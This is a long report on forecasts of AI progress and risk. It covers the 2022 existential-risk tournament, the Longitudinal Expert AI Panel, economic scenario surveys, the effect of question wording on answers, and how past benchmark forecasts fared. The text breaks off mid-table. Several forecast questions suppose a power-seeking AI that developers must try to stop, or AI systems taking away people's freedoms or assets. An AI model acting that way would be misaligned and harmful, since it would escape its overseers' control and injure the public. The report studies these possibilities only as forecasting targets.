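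A participant in the 2023 study objected that the 11 sceptics had been chosen because they disagreed. Failing to persuade committed sceptics is much weaker evidence against an argument than failing to persuade 11 superforecasters picked at random. The sceptics' forecasting records also came from geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and several people on the concerned side had records as good or better.

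The superforecaster answered that the XPT hadn't selected people for scepticism, and most of its superforecasters hadn't changed their forecasts either. One of the two domain experts on the sceptical side added that the result was still somewhat informative, since the sceptics could have found flaws in their reasoning and raised their forecasts by a few percentage points. Both replies are partly persuasive, but the XPT had ordinary superforecasters and patchy discussion, while the 2023 study had intensive discussion and only the more sceptical superforecasters. Nobody has yet tried 80 hours of good discussion with superforecasters who started at, say, 3%, and they might be easier to persuade in either direction.

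The two studies do more to rule out explanations for the gap than to identify the right one. Neither ignorance of the other side's arguments nor disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive this century can account for most of it. A general difference in accuracy doesn't explain it either, because superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on the XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

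The way participants were recruited makes it hard to separate the possible causes of the disagreement. In the XPT, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the groups differed in social circle as well as profession. The 2023 study added to the problem by recruiting its concerned participants through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community. Samotsvety's members, many of whom have both excellent forecasting records and ties to that community, gave estimates much closer to the concerned group's, which suggests that forecasting skill alone doesn't lead to low estimates.

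The 2023 figures also depend on very few people. Each side had 11, so the medians of 20% and 0.12% are each one person's forecast, the sixth-highest on that side.

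## Repeated panels of superforecasters and AI experts since 2025

The 2022 tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and very few of its AI experts forecast the date of advanced AI. If a later survey of other people gives different numbers, nobody can tell whether forecasters have changed their minds or the new group always thought differently. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about AI roughly once a month. The institute plans to run it for at least three years.

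### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys. In all, 339 experts completed at least one.

| Group | People | Where the institute found them |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Most-cited AI authors and top-rated papers at leading conferences |
| AI industry | 76 | Contributors to leading models and staff of heavily funded AI companies |
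| Economists | 68 | Well-cited work on AI and technology, economics conferences on AI, a standing panel of leading US economists |
| AI policy | 119 | Research staff at think tanks and similar institutions |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Good Judgment Inc |
| Public | 1,400 | Mostly keen participants in the institute's earlier online studies |

Each survey has five or six questions, with background data and resolution criteria, and participants explain their forecasts in writing. Experts receive about $167 per survey and superforecasters half that, plus prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. The median superforecaster nevertheless spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the median expert.

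Of the 67 superforecasters the institute invited, 60 took part, compared with fewer than one in ten of the experts it invited. The experts who answered included a larger share of people with ties to effective altruism than those invited (28% against 14%) and a smaller share of staff from leading AI labs (8% against 18%). To correct for this, the institute gives more weight to answers from under-represented groups, and this weighting hardly changed the results. But it can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as how much someone enjoys speculating about AI.

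Because the same people keep answering, the institute can compare each person's forecasts over time and check whether people who do well on questions about next year have different views about 2040. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of LEAP's researchers, argues for tracking beliefs about risk in this way. His model is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected forecasts of inflation and growth since the 1960s.

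### Where superforecasters and experts stand

In the first three surveys, superforecasters mostly agreed with experts. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. The groups did not differ statistically significantly in 69% of cases, while superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. This is limited evidence of agreement, because the 68 forecasts came from only 14 questions and a group of 60 is small enough that real differences could go undetected.

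Later surveys found much the same pattern, including the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (late 2025). The table adds forecasts from two spring 2026 surveys, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). All these forecasts are group medians, and all the questions extend beyond 2026.

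| Question | Survey date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 2025 | 8% | 20% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved US drugs, 2040 | 2025 | 45% | 25% |
| Capacity of the world's largest class of data centres, end of 2030 | Late 2025 | 86 GW | 92 GW |
| Three companies with five or fewer staff are each worth $10 billion | Late 2025 | 2033 | 2032 |
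| AGI before 2100 | Spring 2026 | 80% | 80% |
| Year of AGI, if before 2100 | Spring 2026 | 2047 | 2050 |
| Major harm caused by AI by 2050 | Spring 2026 | 70% | 62% |
| US, UK or EU restricts the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 | Spring 2026 | 50% | 50% |

For the AGI question, a commercially available system must be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Participants forecast when more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that such a system exists, which could be before or after it actually arrives.

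The 2047 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so the superforecasters' overall chance of AGI by 2047 is only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), though multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate. By the same reasoning, the experts' overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters appear to have brought their dates forward a lot since May 2023, when Good Judgment's panel gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070, but that panel's definition covered any human job, while LEAP's excludes physical work.

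"Major harm" means an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Participants most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Both groups gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2035.

On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension nearly met the criteria for the question about restricting a release, but it didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

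The best evidence that superforecasters have changed their minds comes from a question that LEAP asked in summer 2025 and repeated in spring 2026. It uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Participants gave probabilities for the level AI would reach by 2040. These are the average expected levels for people who answered both times:

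| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts fell by about half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. The outcome superforecasters most often picked as likeliest changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by 2026. They also expected faster progress than experts did on a measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete.

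Superforecasters were also more optimistic about AI's effects. About 70% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

A survey from June and July 2026 asked about AI's possible benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it's rapid. Superforecasters also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but by a smaller margin. Many participants thought the main obstacles were poverty and weak health systems, which new drugs wouldn't fix. None of the groups expected people around the world to become much more satisfied with their lives, however fast AI improved.

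### The misreported question about rapid progress

The survey for the first LEAP report asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid", rather than "moderate" or "slow", as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert answered 23%. The report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, although the survey hadn't asked experts how likely that was.

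Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then showed that the report had mixed up three questions with different answers. Take someone who really does think rapid progress is 23% likely:

| Question | Where it appeared | This person's best answer |
|---|---|---|
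| How likely is rapid progress? | Main text | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid" overall? | A footnote | 36% |
| What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? | The survey | 35% |

The 36% comes from assuming that the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% likely to choose it by mistake if it isn't (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). The 35% comes from assuming that 85% of panellists would say "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% would if it isn't. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the average of those two percentages, weighted by the probability of each case (0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%). If LEAP used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%.

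Few people would do this arithmetic during a survey, especially for a question three and a half pages long. Some probably just gave their own probability of rapid progress, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted to misreading the question. The 23% therefore mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can now separate them.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same correction to *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the project.

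The researchers defended asking about the panel's future answers because they can score those, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. They also said that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, which seems right because most of the evidence for those findings comes from other questions. But this was one of the few questions about AI progress in general, and the one that people were most likely to quote if they wanted to know whether AI would soon transform the world. titotal suggests asking people for their own probability, and then adding questions about the panel that the institute can score.

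Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots that could load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less had no lower option to choose, so their answers could look more optimistic about AI than they were themselves.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes a different complaint about a survey from early 2026, alleging that the institute's summary left out qualifications that were in the full report.

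### Forecasts of AI's effects on the economy

LEAP surveys are too short to examine in depth how AI would change any one part of life. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used a survey that took eight hours on average. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers collected answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They had contacted 4,866 experts, so those who took part were a small and unusually willing minority.

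Participants forecast the US economy overall and under three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
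- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can do years of research in months or days.

On average, superforecasters gave the slow scenario 45% and the rapid one 13%, while economists gave them 39% and 14%. The researchers asked how likely an expert panel would be to judge each scenario the best match, which avoids the confusion between probabilities and percentages of panellists. The middle half of AI experts gave the rapid scenario between 5% and 20%, while the middle half of LEAP's experts had given it between 10% and 30%. The difference is in the direction titotal's argument predicts, although the two groups also contained different people.

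The median forecasts for around 2050 were:

| | Superforecasters | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Annual economic growth, rapid scenario | 4.0% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or seeking work, overall | 58.2% | 58.3% | 60% |
| Adults working or seeking work, rapid scenario | 54.6% | 55% | 54% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, overall | 74.5% | 75% | 75% |
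| Wealth held by the richest 10%, rapid scenario | 75% | 80% | 80% |

For comparison, growth averaged 2.4% a year in the five years to 2025, 62.6% of adults were working or looking for work in January 2025, and the richest 10% held 71.2% of wealth in 2023.

Superforecasters were closer to economists than to AI experts on growth, but they differed from the economists on work. In the rapid scenario, they expected AI to assist with 33% of work hours in 2050, while economists expected 62%. They also expected white-collar jobs to shrink to 16% of the labour force, while economists expected the share to stay at about 20%. Perhaps superforecasters expected AI to replace office workers rather than assist them, but the medians alone aren't enough to establish this.

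All three groups expected economic growth rates that rich countries have seen before, even if machines outperform people at most tasks. Economists explained that electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

The AI experts in this survey had much less radical expectations for growth than the concerned participants in the institute's 2023 debate, who gave a 43% chance of world growth above 15% in some year before 2070. In the rapid scenario, the median AI expert gave only a 10% chance that US growth would average more than 9.3% around 2050. The first forecast is about a single year of world growth and the second about a five-year US average, but the gap is large enough to suggest that different groups of "AI experts" can have very different expectations.

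Economists might disagree about growth because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tried to separate the two by combining each person's probability for the rapid scenario with their range of forecasts if that scenario did or did not happen. They found that most of the long-run disagreement was about the economic effects. This assumes that everyone imagined roughly the same AI abilities when reading the scenarios.

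### Whether the 2022 gap has closed

In 2022, superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, 14 years later than the AI experts' median of 2046. In 2026 the order was reversed, with superforecasters' median date for AGI three years earlier than the experts'.

But the experts' date also moved four years later, from 2046 to 2050, during a period of very fast AI progress. The nine AI experts of 2022 probably wouldn't have moved their date later. LEAP's experts are a much larger and more varied group, and they answered a different question. In 2022 a system only had to pass a fixed set of tests, while LEAP's AGI has to beat most professionals in every office occupation and then convince most of the panel, which could easily take longer. But LEAP's dates leave out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century, which makes them earlier.

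Adding economists and policy researchers probably didn't cause the later date. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between LEAP's four kinds of expert and found a significant difference in only 7.8% of them, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. Ties to effective altruism may matter more. They were common among the experts in the 2022 tournament, whereas LEAP weights its expert sample so that people with such ties make up about 12% of it. That weighting made little difference to LEAP's early results, but those results came from questions about AI's abilities, use and effects on society, not the risk of catastrophe.

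On catastrophe, the 2022 medians were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters by 2100. LEAP used almost the same definition in spring 2026, but asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives the medians for experts only:

| AI catastrophe by | Experts, slow progress | Experts, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
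| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

LEAP's experts put the risk this century slightly below 12%, even if AI progress is rapid. The 2022 AI experts gave 12% without assuming rapid progress. If progress is slow, the LEAP experts' estimate is about the same as the 2022 superforecasters'. For the period to 2030, their estimates in both scenarios are higher than the 0.01% that *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports for superforecasters in 2022.

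The gap on catastrophe may therefore have narrowed because the institute now surveys less worried experts, rather than because superforecasters have become more worried. The summary leaves out superforecasters' figures, so it doesn't show whether their views have changed. Their 70% forecast for major harm doesn't show this either, because that question requires 50 deaths, while an AI catastrophe would require more than 800 million.

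## What clients ask for and how the wording changes the answer

Some differences between these forecasts come from the questions. Good Judgment, Samotsvety and the Forecasting Research Institute have all asked when AGI will arrive, but they used different definitions, and AI could meet one definition decades before another. Clients also want forecasts for different purposes, which affects how much they can learn from the answers.

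### Three kinds of commission

The simplest request is for the probability that a specific event will happen by a specific date. Epoch AI made this kind of request when it asked Samotsvety for AGI dates to include in a review of other forecasts. The client can compare the number with other people's forecasts and eventually with the outcome, but it can't decide what to do from the number alone.

A client can also ask forecasters to review an argument, as the Future Fund did with Carlsmith's report. This takes longer and produces answers that are hard to score, but the client learns which steps the forecasters doubt.

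The other main product is a set of conditional forecasts to inform a decision. Suppose an AI company asks for the chance of a serious accident if it releases a model now, and the chance if it waits six months. If the answers are 10% and 7%, the company can weigh a reduction in risk of three percentage points against the disadvantages of waiting.

Forecasts of what would happen under each option are probably the most useful kind for someone with a choice to make, but they are hard to check. A company deciding whether to delay a model's release will either wait or not, so nobody will find out whether the forecast for the other option was accurate. Forecasters may also treat the choice itself as evidence. A company that delays a release may have found something wrong with the model, so a forecaster could reasonably expect more accidents after a delay even if waiting makes the model safer. The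 client has to make clear that it is asking about the effect of waiting.

Researchers use conditional forecasts too. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then said how their answers would change if large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, reached certain scores on tests, and if various safeguards were in place. The experts thought the risk would rise substantially if the models reached those scores. Metaculus took a less formal approach in 2023, when its Pro Forecasters and subject experts spent two days assessing policies for reducing AI risk.

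### OpenAI's forecasters and the release of GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was worried about "acceleration risk", meaning that the release might set off a race among AI developers, lower safety standards and bring forward more powerful systems. According to its *GPT-4 System Card*, the company recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions. It asked them for conditional forecasts of how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the release would affect concrete signs of acceleration.

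The forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4's release by a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements to the model. It did not wait another six months, which would have moved the release to about September 2023.

OpenAI said it had learned from recent launches that a quiet announcement may do little to limit publicity when a product gives people easy access to new abilities. It was probably referring to ChatGPT, which became famous despite its quiet launch in November 2022.

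It's hard to tell from this account whether OpenAI made a mistake by not waiting. The system card doesn't give probabilities, name the forecasters, or list the signs of acceleration they considered. OpenAI overrode an important warning if the forecasters expected a large benefit from delay, but if they expected a tiny one, going ahead could have been sensible even for a company that took the forecast seriously. OpenAI called its approach to forecasting acceleration experimental, and it alone decided how much of the result to publish.

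### The Swift Centre's work on AI

Little of the Swift Centre's AI work for clients is public. Its case study of the Google DeepMind commission says the forecasters considered whether the abilities DeepMind was testing for would make AI a more prominent global issue. But the case study doesn't include the questions or probabilities, or name the DeepMind paper that used the forecasts. The centre's executive director has said that it has informed decisions at leading AI companies, but could not give details.

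The centre has been more open about a policy-writing competition that it launched in February 2026. It published five forecasts about AI over the following 18 to 24 months, covering autonomous AI agents, jobs in British finance and IT, a possible AI market bubble, autonomous weapons and biological threats. Entrants chose one forecast and wrote advice for a political leader. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* (2026) reports 29 submissions, including one on how India should prepare for a crash in the AI chip market. The outcomes should be known by early 2028, but five forecasts will be too few to judge the team's accuracy with much confidence.

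The competition reflects the executive director's view of what is wrong with forecasting. In an April 2026 essay, *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, the director argues that forecasters spend weeks perfecting resolution criteria for questions that officials never asked. Senior officials often don't know which risks to examine. If a percentage gets into a minister's briefing, staff may send it back for being too technical. The director also claims that probabilities are most useful for exposing disagreement, for example when two people in the same meeting discover that their estimates differ by 40 percentage points.

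A former analyst agreed in a comment that good clients care less about the published number than about questioning the forecaster's assumptions and asking how different ones would change the answer. Their questions amount to an informal set of conditional forecasts. The Swift Centre's director has an interest in this argument, since the centre sells workshops as well as forecasts, but it's a fair criticism of many commissions. It's a weaker argument for worrying less about wording, at least for questions about AGI, where changing the definition can matter much more than a few points of accuracy.

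### What counts as AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) divides the arrival of AGI into three stages: capability, deployment and societal transformation. An AI system might pass every test years before businesses use it widely, and it might take many more years to transform the economy. The definitions that forecasting teams have used fall at different points along this path:

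| What has to happen | Who answered | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 50% by 2060 |
| AI passes an adversarial Turing test against well-informed people who can consult experts | Samotsvety, January 2023 | 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050, 81% by 2100 |
| Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
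| AI can do any human's job for $25 an hour or less | Good Judgment's panel, May 2023 | 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070, 60% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as much as that would | Samotsvety, September 2022 | 32% within 20 years, 73% by 2100 |
| The same | XPT superforecasters, survey after the tournament | 13% by 2070 |

Passing a Turing test doesn't guarantee any economic effect, since the AI might cost too much to replace workers. The $25 rule deals with cost, but "any job" includes plumbing and nursing, so the definition of AGI might not be met until there are cheap and skilful robots.

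The second half of the labour definition makes it looser. AI that left some jobs to people could still qualify if its effects were profound enough, but forecasters have to decide for themselves what "profound enough" means. The question about Bostrom avoids that problem by letting one philosopher decide. It should be easy to resolve, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's standards as well as the technology.

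### The same definition with different forecasters

The labour definition allows the closest comparison between teams, because Samotsvety and the XPT's superforecasters answered almost the same wording within a few months of each other. Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance by late 2042. The XPT superforecasters gave it 13% by 2070, less than half Samotsvety's figure despite the 27 extra years.

The gap is wider if both forecasts have the same deadline. Samotsvety gave no figure for 2070, but it can be estimated from its forecasts of a 32% chance of AGI by 2042 and 73% by 2100. If AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year between those dates, provided it has not already arrived, the chance by 2070 is about 56%, more than four times the XPT's 13%. The same method gives an XPT figure of about 6% by 2042, compared with Samotsvety's 32%.

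The definition can't explain a gap this large, and neither can AI news between the two surveys. Hadshar reports that the XPT survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, after Samotsvety's poll and mostly after the release of ChatGPT. That release should, if anything, have raised the XPT estimates.

Who took part and how they prepared better explain the fourfold difference between Samotsvety's forecast and the XPT survey's. Samotsvety's eleven forecasters had chosen to spend weeks discussing a report on AI risk. The 78 superforecasters in the XPT survey answered alone, with no reward for accuracy, although many had just spent months on the tournament. Different ways of combining the answers are unlikely to account for a gap that large.

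Professional knowledge of AI doesn't explain the gap between the superforecasters and Samotsvety either. The XPT's 23 AI domain experts gave a median of 20% by 2070 on this question, closer to the superforecasters' figure than to Samotsvety's. The experts and superforecasters were much further apart on the question about Bostrom.

### The same forecasters with different wording

The XPT survey also shows how much wording can change one group's forecasts. During the tournament, the superforecasters who completed the survey had given a 21% chance that Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050, and 74.9% by 2100. A straight line between those figures gives a little over 40% by 2070, about three times the 13% for AI that can replace human labour.

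A forecaster could hold both views if they expected Bostrom to announce that AGI exists long before AI could do everyone's work. But at most 31 of the survey's superforecasters had answered the Bostrom question, so the two medians come from different numbers of people. Those who answered it had also discussed it in teams and could win rewards for their answers, while the survey had no team discussion or rewards.

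Another pair of questions is harder to excuse. The survey asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as world economic output rising more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year. It also asked for the chance of the same economic growth by 2100, without calling it transformative AI:

| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
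| 78 superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| 58 experts of all kinds | 16% | 10% |
| 23 AI domain experts | 15% | 5% |

The later deadline gives the event 30 more years to happen, so its probability can't be lower. If everyone had been consistent, the group medians would have been too, so some people must have given a lower probability for the longer period. The label may have led them to think about AI breakthroughs in one question and the history of economic growth in the other. The inconsistency is a much more serious problem for the AI experts' estimates, because the superforecasters' medians differ by less than a percentage point.

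Respondents' verbal answers didn't match their percentages well either. About 26% of the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years, by the end of 2072. For experts, the figures were about 36% and 61%. Two or three extra years can hardly explain the gap. People may agree with a statement because it sounds plausible, then give it a probability below 50% when asked for a number.

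Good Judgment's panel had a similar problem in May 2023. It gave an 80% chance to Carlsmith's Timelines premise, that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance to AGI by then and 60% to AGI by 2100. Taken at face value, the medians imply at least a 20% chance that people could build APS systems by 2070 but that no AI could do every job for $25 an hour by 2100.

Some gap between the two forecasts is reasonable, because APS systems don't have to do every job. The premise was also about whether people could build these systems, while the AGI question was about whether AGI would exist. But this difference shouldn't matter much, because the panel gave a 90% chance of strong incentives to build APS systems if they became feasible. Perhaps the forecasters thought robots would lag decades behind. They may also have been more willing to accept the first premise of an argument because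 they could still reject the argument at a later step.

One AI expert on the panel answered every question twice, once for each of two meanings of "strategic awareness", the S in APS. These double answers were distorting the medians in the public spreadsheet, so Carlsmith averaged them, according to *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Averaging made the spreadsheet easier to summarise but hid how much the expert's answers depended on the definition.

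### Percentages and odds

The answer format can matter as well as the question's wording. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public gave far lower chances of human extinction when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when they answered in percentages. On a percentage scale, 1% looks very small, and people who are slightly worried may choose it without thinking about what it means. With odds, one in a million is as easy to write as one in a hundred.

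Trained forecasters are probably less vulnerable to this. They practise using percentages, and some give estimates far below 1% even when asked for a percentage. Two of the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument put its overall probability below 0.00001%, and the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%.

Ordinary tournament questions give superforecasters little practice in distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance. Randomly assigning superforecasters to the two formats would test this directly. Until someone runs that experiment, a client could ask each forecaster to answer in both formats and follow up on any answers that don't match.

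### Finding questions that would change a forecast

A client worried about extinction needs to know which earlier events should make it more or less worried, because it can't wait until 2100 to learn whether a forecast was right. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such events.

Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening (in some cases, assuming an earlier event had happened). The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how their forecast of extinction would change if the event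 did or didn't happen.

The study scored each question by how much its answer would change a person's forecast on average, weighted by how likely each answer was. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 1%. One event would raise that to 20% but has a 0.1% chance of happening. Another would raise it to 2% but has a 10% chance. On a simple version of the measure, which averages the size of the change across both possible answers, a question about the first event scores about 0.04 percentage points and a question about the second scores 0.2, which makes the second about five times as informative.

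McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. They expressed each score as a percentage of the most information any question could give. These were the top five in each set:

| Question from the interviews | Score | Popular platform question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | 6.34% | "Superalignment" succeeds | 0.28% |
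| AI systems take away important freedoms or assets | 3.55% | Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor's bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers have to try to stop a power-seeking AI | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

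Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the platform ones (p = 0.025). Among those that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, because their users often choose questions that matter in themselves rather than as clues to something else. It still suggests that a client worried about extinction should be wary of commissioning only a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Learning whether machines had matched human intelligence would barely change these superforecasters' estimates of the risk. They mostly wanted to see AI cause real harm before changing their estimates much.

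The resolution criteria for such harms had to be very specific. The question about freedoms and assets, for example, would resolve positively if by 2030 AI systems in some country either stopped at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election or froze assets in a way that affected at least 1% of the population for more than a year.

The experts also cared about concrete harms, but they were more interested than the superforecasters in whether anyone had managed to align advanced AI. The experts were already highly concerned about AI, putting the chance of extinction at 17% on average, while the superforecasters were relatively sceptical. The study therefore can't separate the effects of professional background from those of prior worry. With only eight superforecasters, one unusual answer could have changed an average score substantially.

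The scores measure how much these people expected to change their minds, which may differ from how much they actually will. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this once the first questions resolve in 2030. They also concede that the method took a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully worded questions, and recommend that future studies write only one or two questions per interview.

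## How the forecasts have fared so far

By December 2026, some of the shorter-range AI questions in these exercises had answers. Most were about scores on AI tests, which come in long before any evidence about AGI or catastrophe. Forecasters underestimated progress on nearly all of them. Superforecasters were further off than AI experts in the 2022 tournament, but the two groups have made similar mistakes in LEAP.

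### The tournament's first 38 answers

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 XPT questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. (It seems to count each deadline of the original 59 questions separately.) Four of the 38 questions directly concerned AI's abilities. Three covered the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

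The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had put on the actual outcomes:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
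| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups were surprised, superforecasters much more so, but the two were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

These results are compatible because four questions out of 38 have little effect on the average. If each of the four had been a yes-or-no question with a Brier score, the superforecasters would have averaged 0.82 on them and the experts 0.58. The superforecasters could have cancelled that gap with an advantage of less than 0.03 on each of the other 34 questions.

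Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

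The typical participant also failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Participants still did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations lower.

Median forecasts, which are closer to what a client buys, were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend line.

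The institute had also hoped to learn whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about the long run, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This is consistent with the large misses on AI, because the accuracy scores cover every subject and most of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Someone who foresaw the Olympiad result could have lost that advantage by forecasting poorly on hydrogen. So the scores don't favour either the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction caused by AI or the AI experts' estimate of 3%.

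### Earlier misses on the same tests

Forecasters had been badly wrong about MATH and MMLU before the XPT ended. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley whose research group had created MATH, commissioned forecasts of four AI benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate predictions. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. Hypermind's forecasters used much the same methods as superforecaster teams, including base rates and trends, but they weren't a superforecaster team.

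The first deadline was 30 June 2022. Steinhardt reported the results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022):

| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual |
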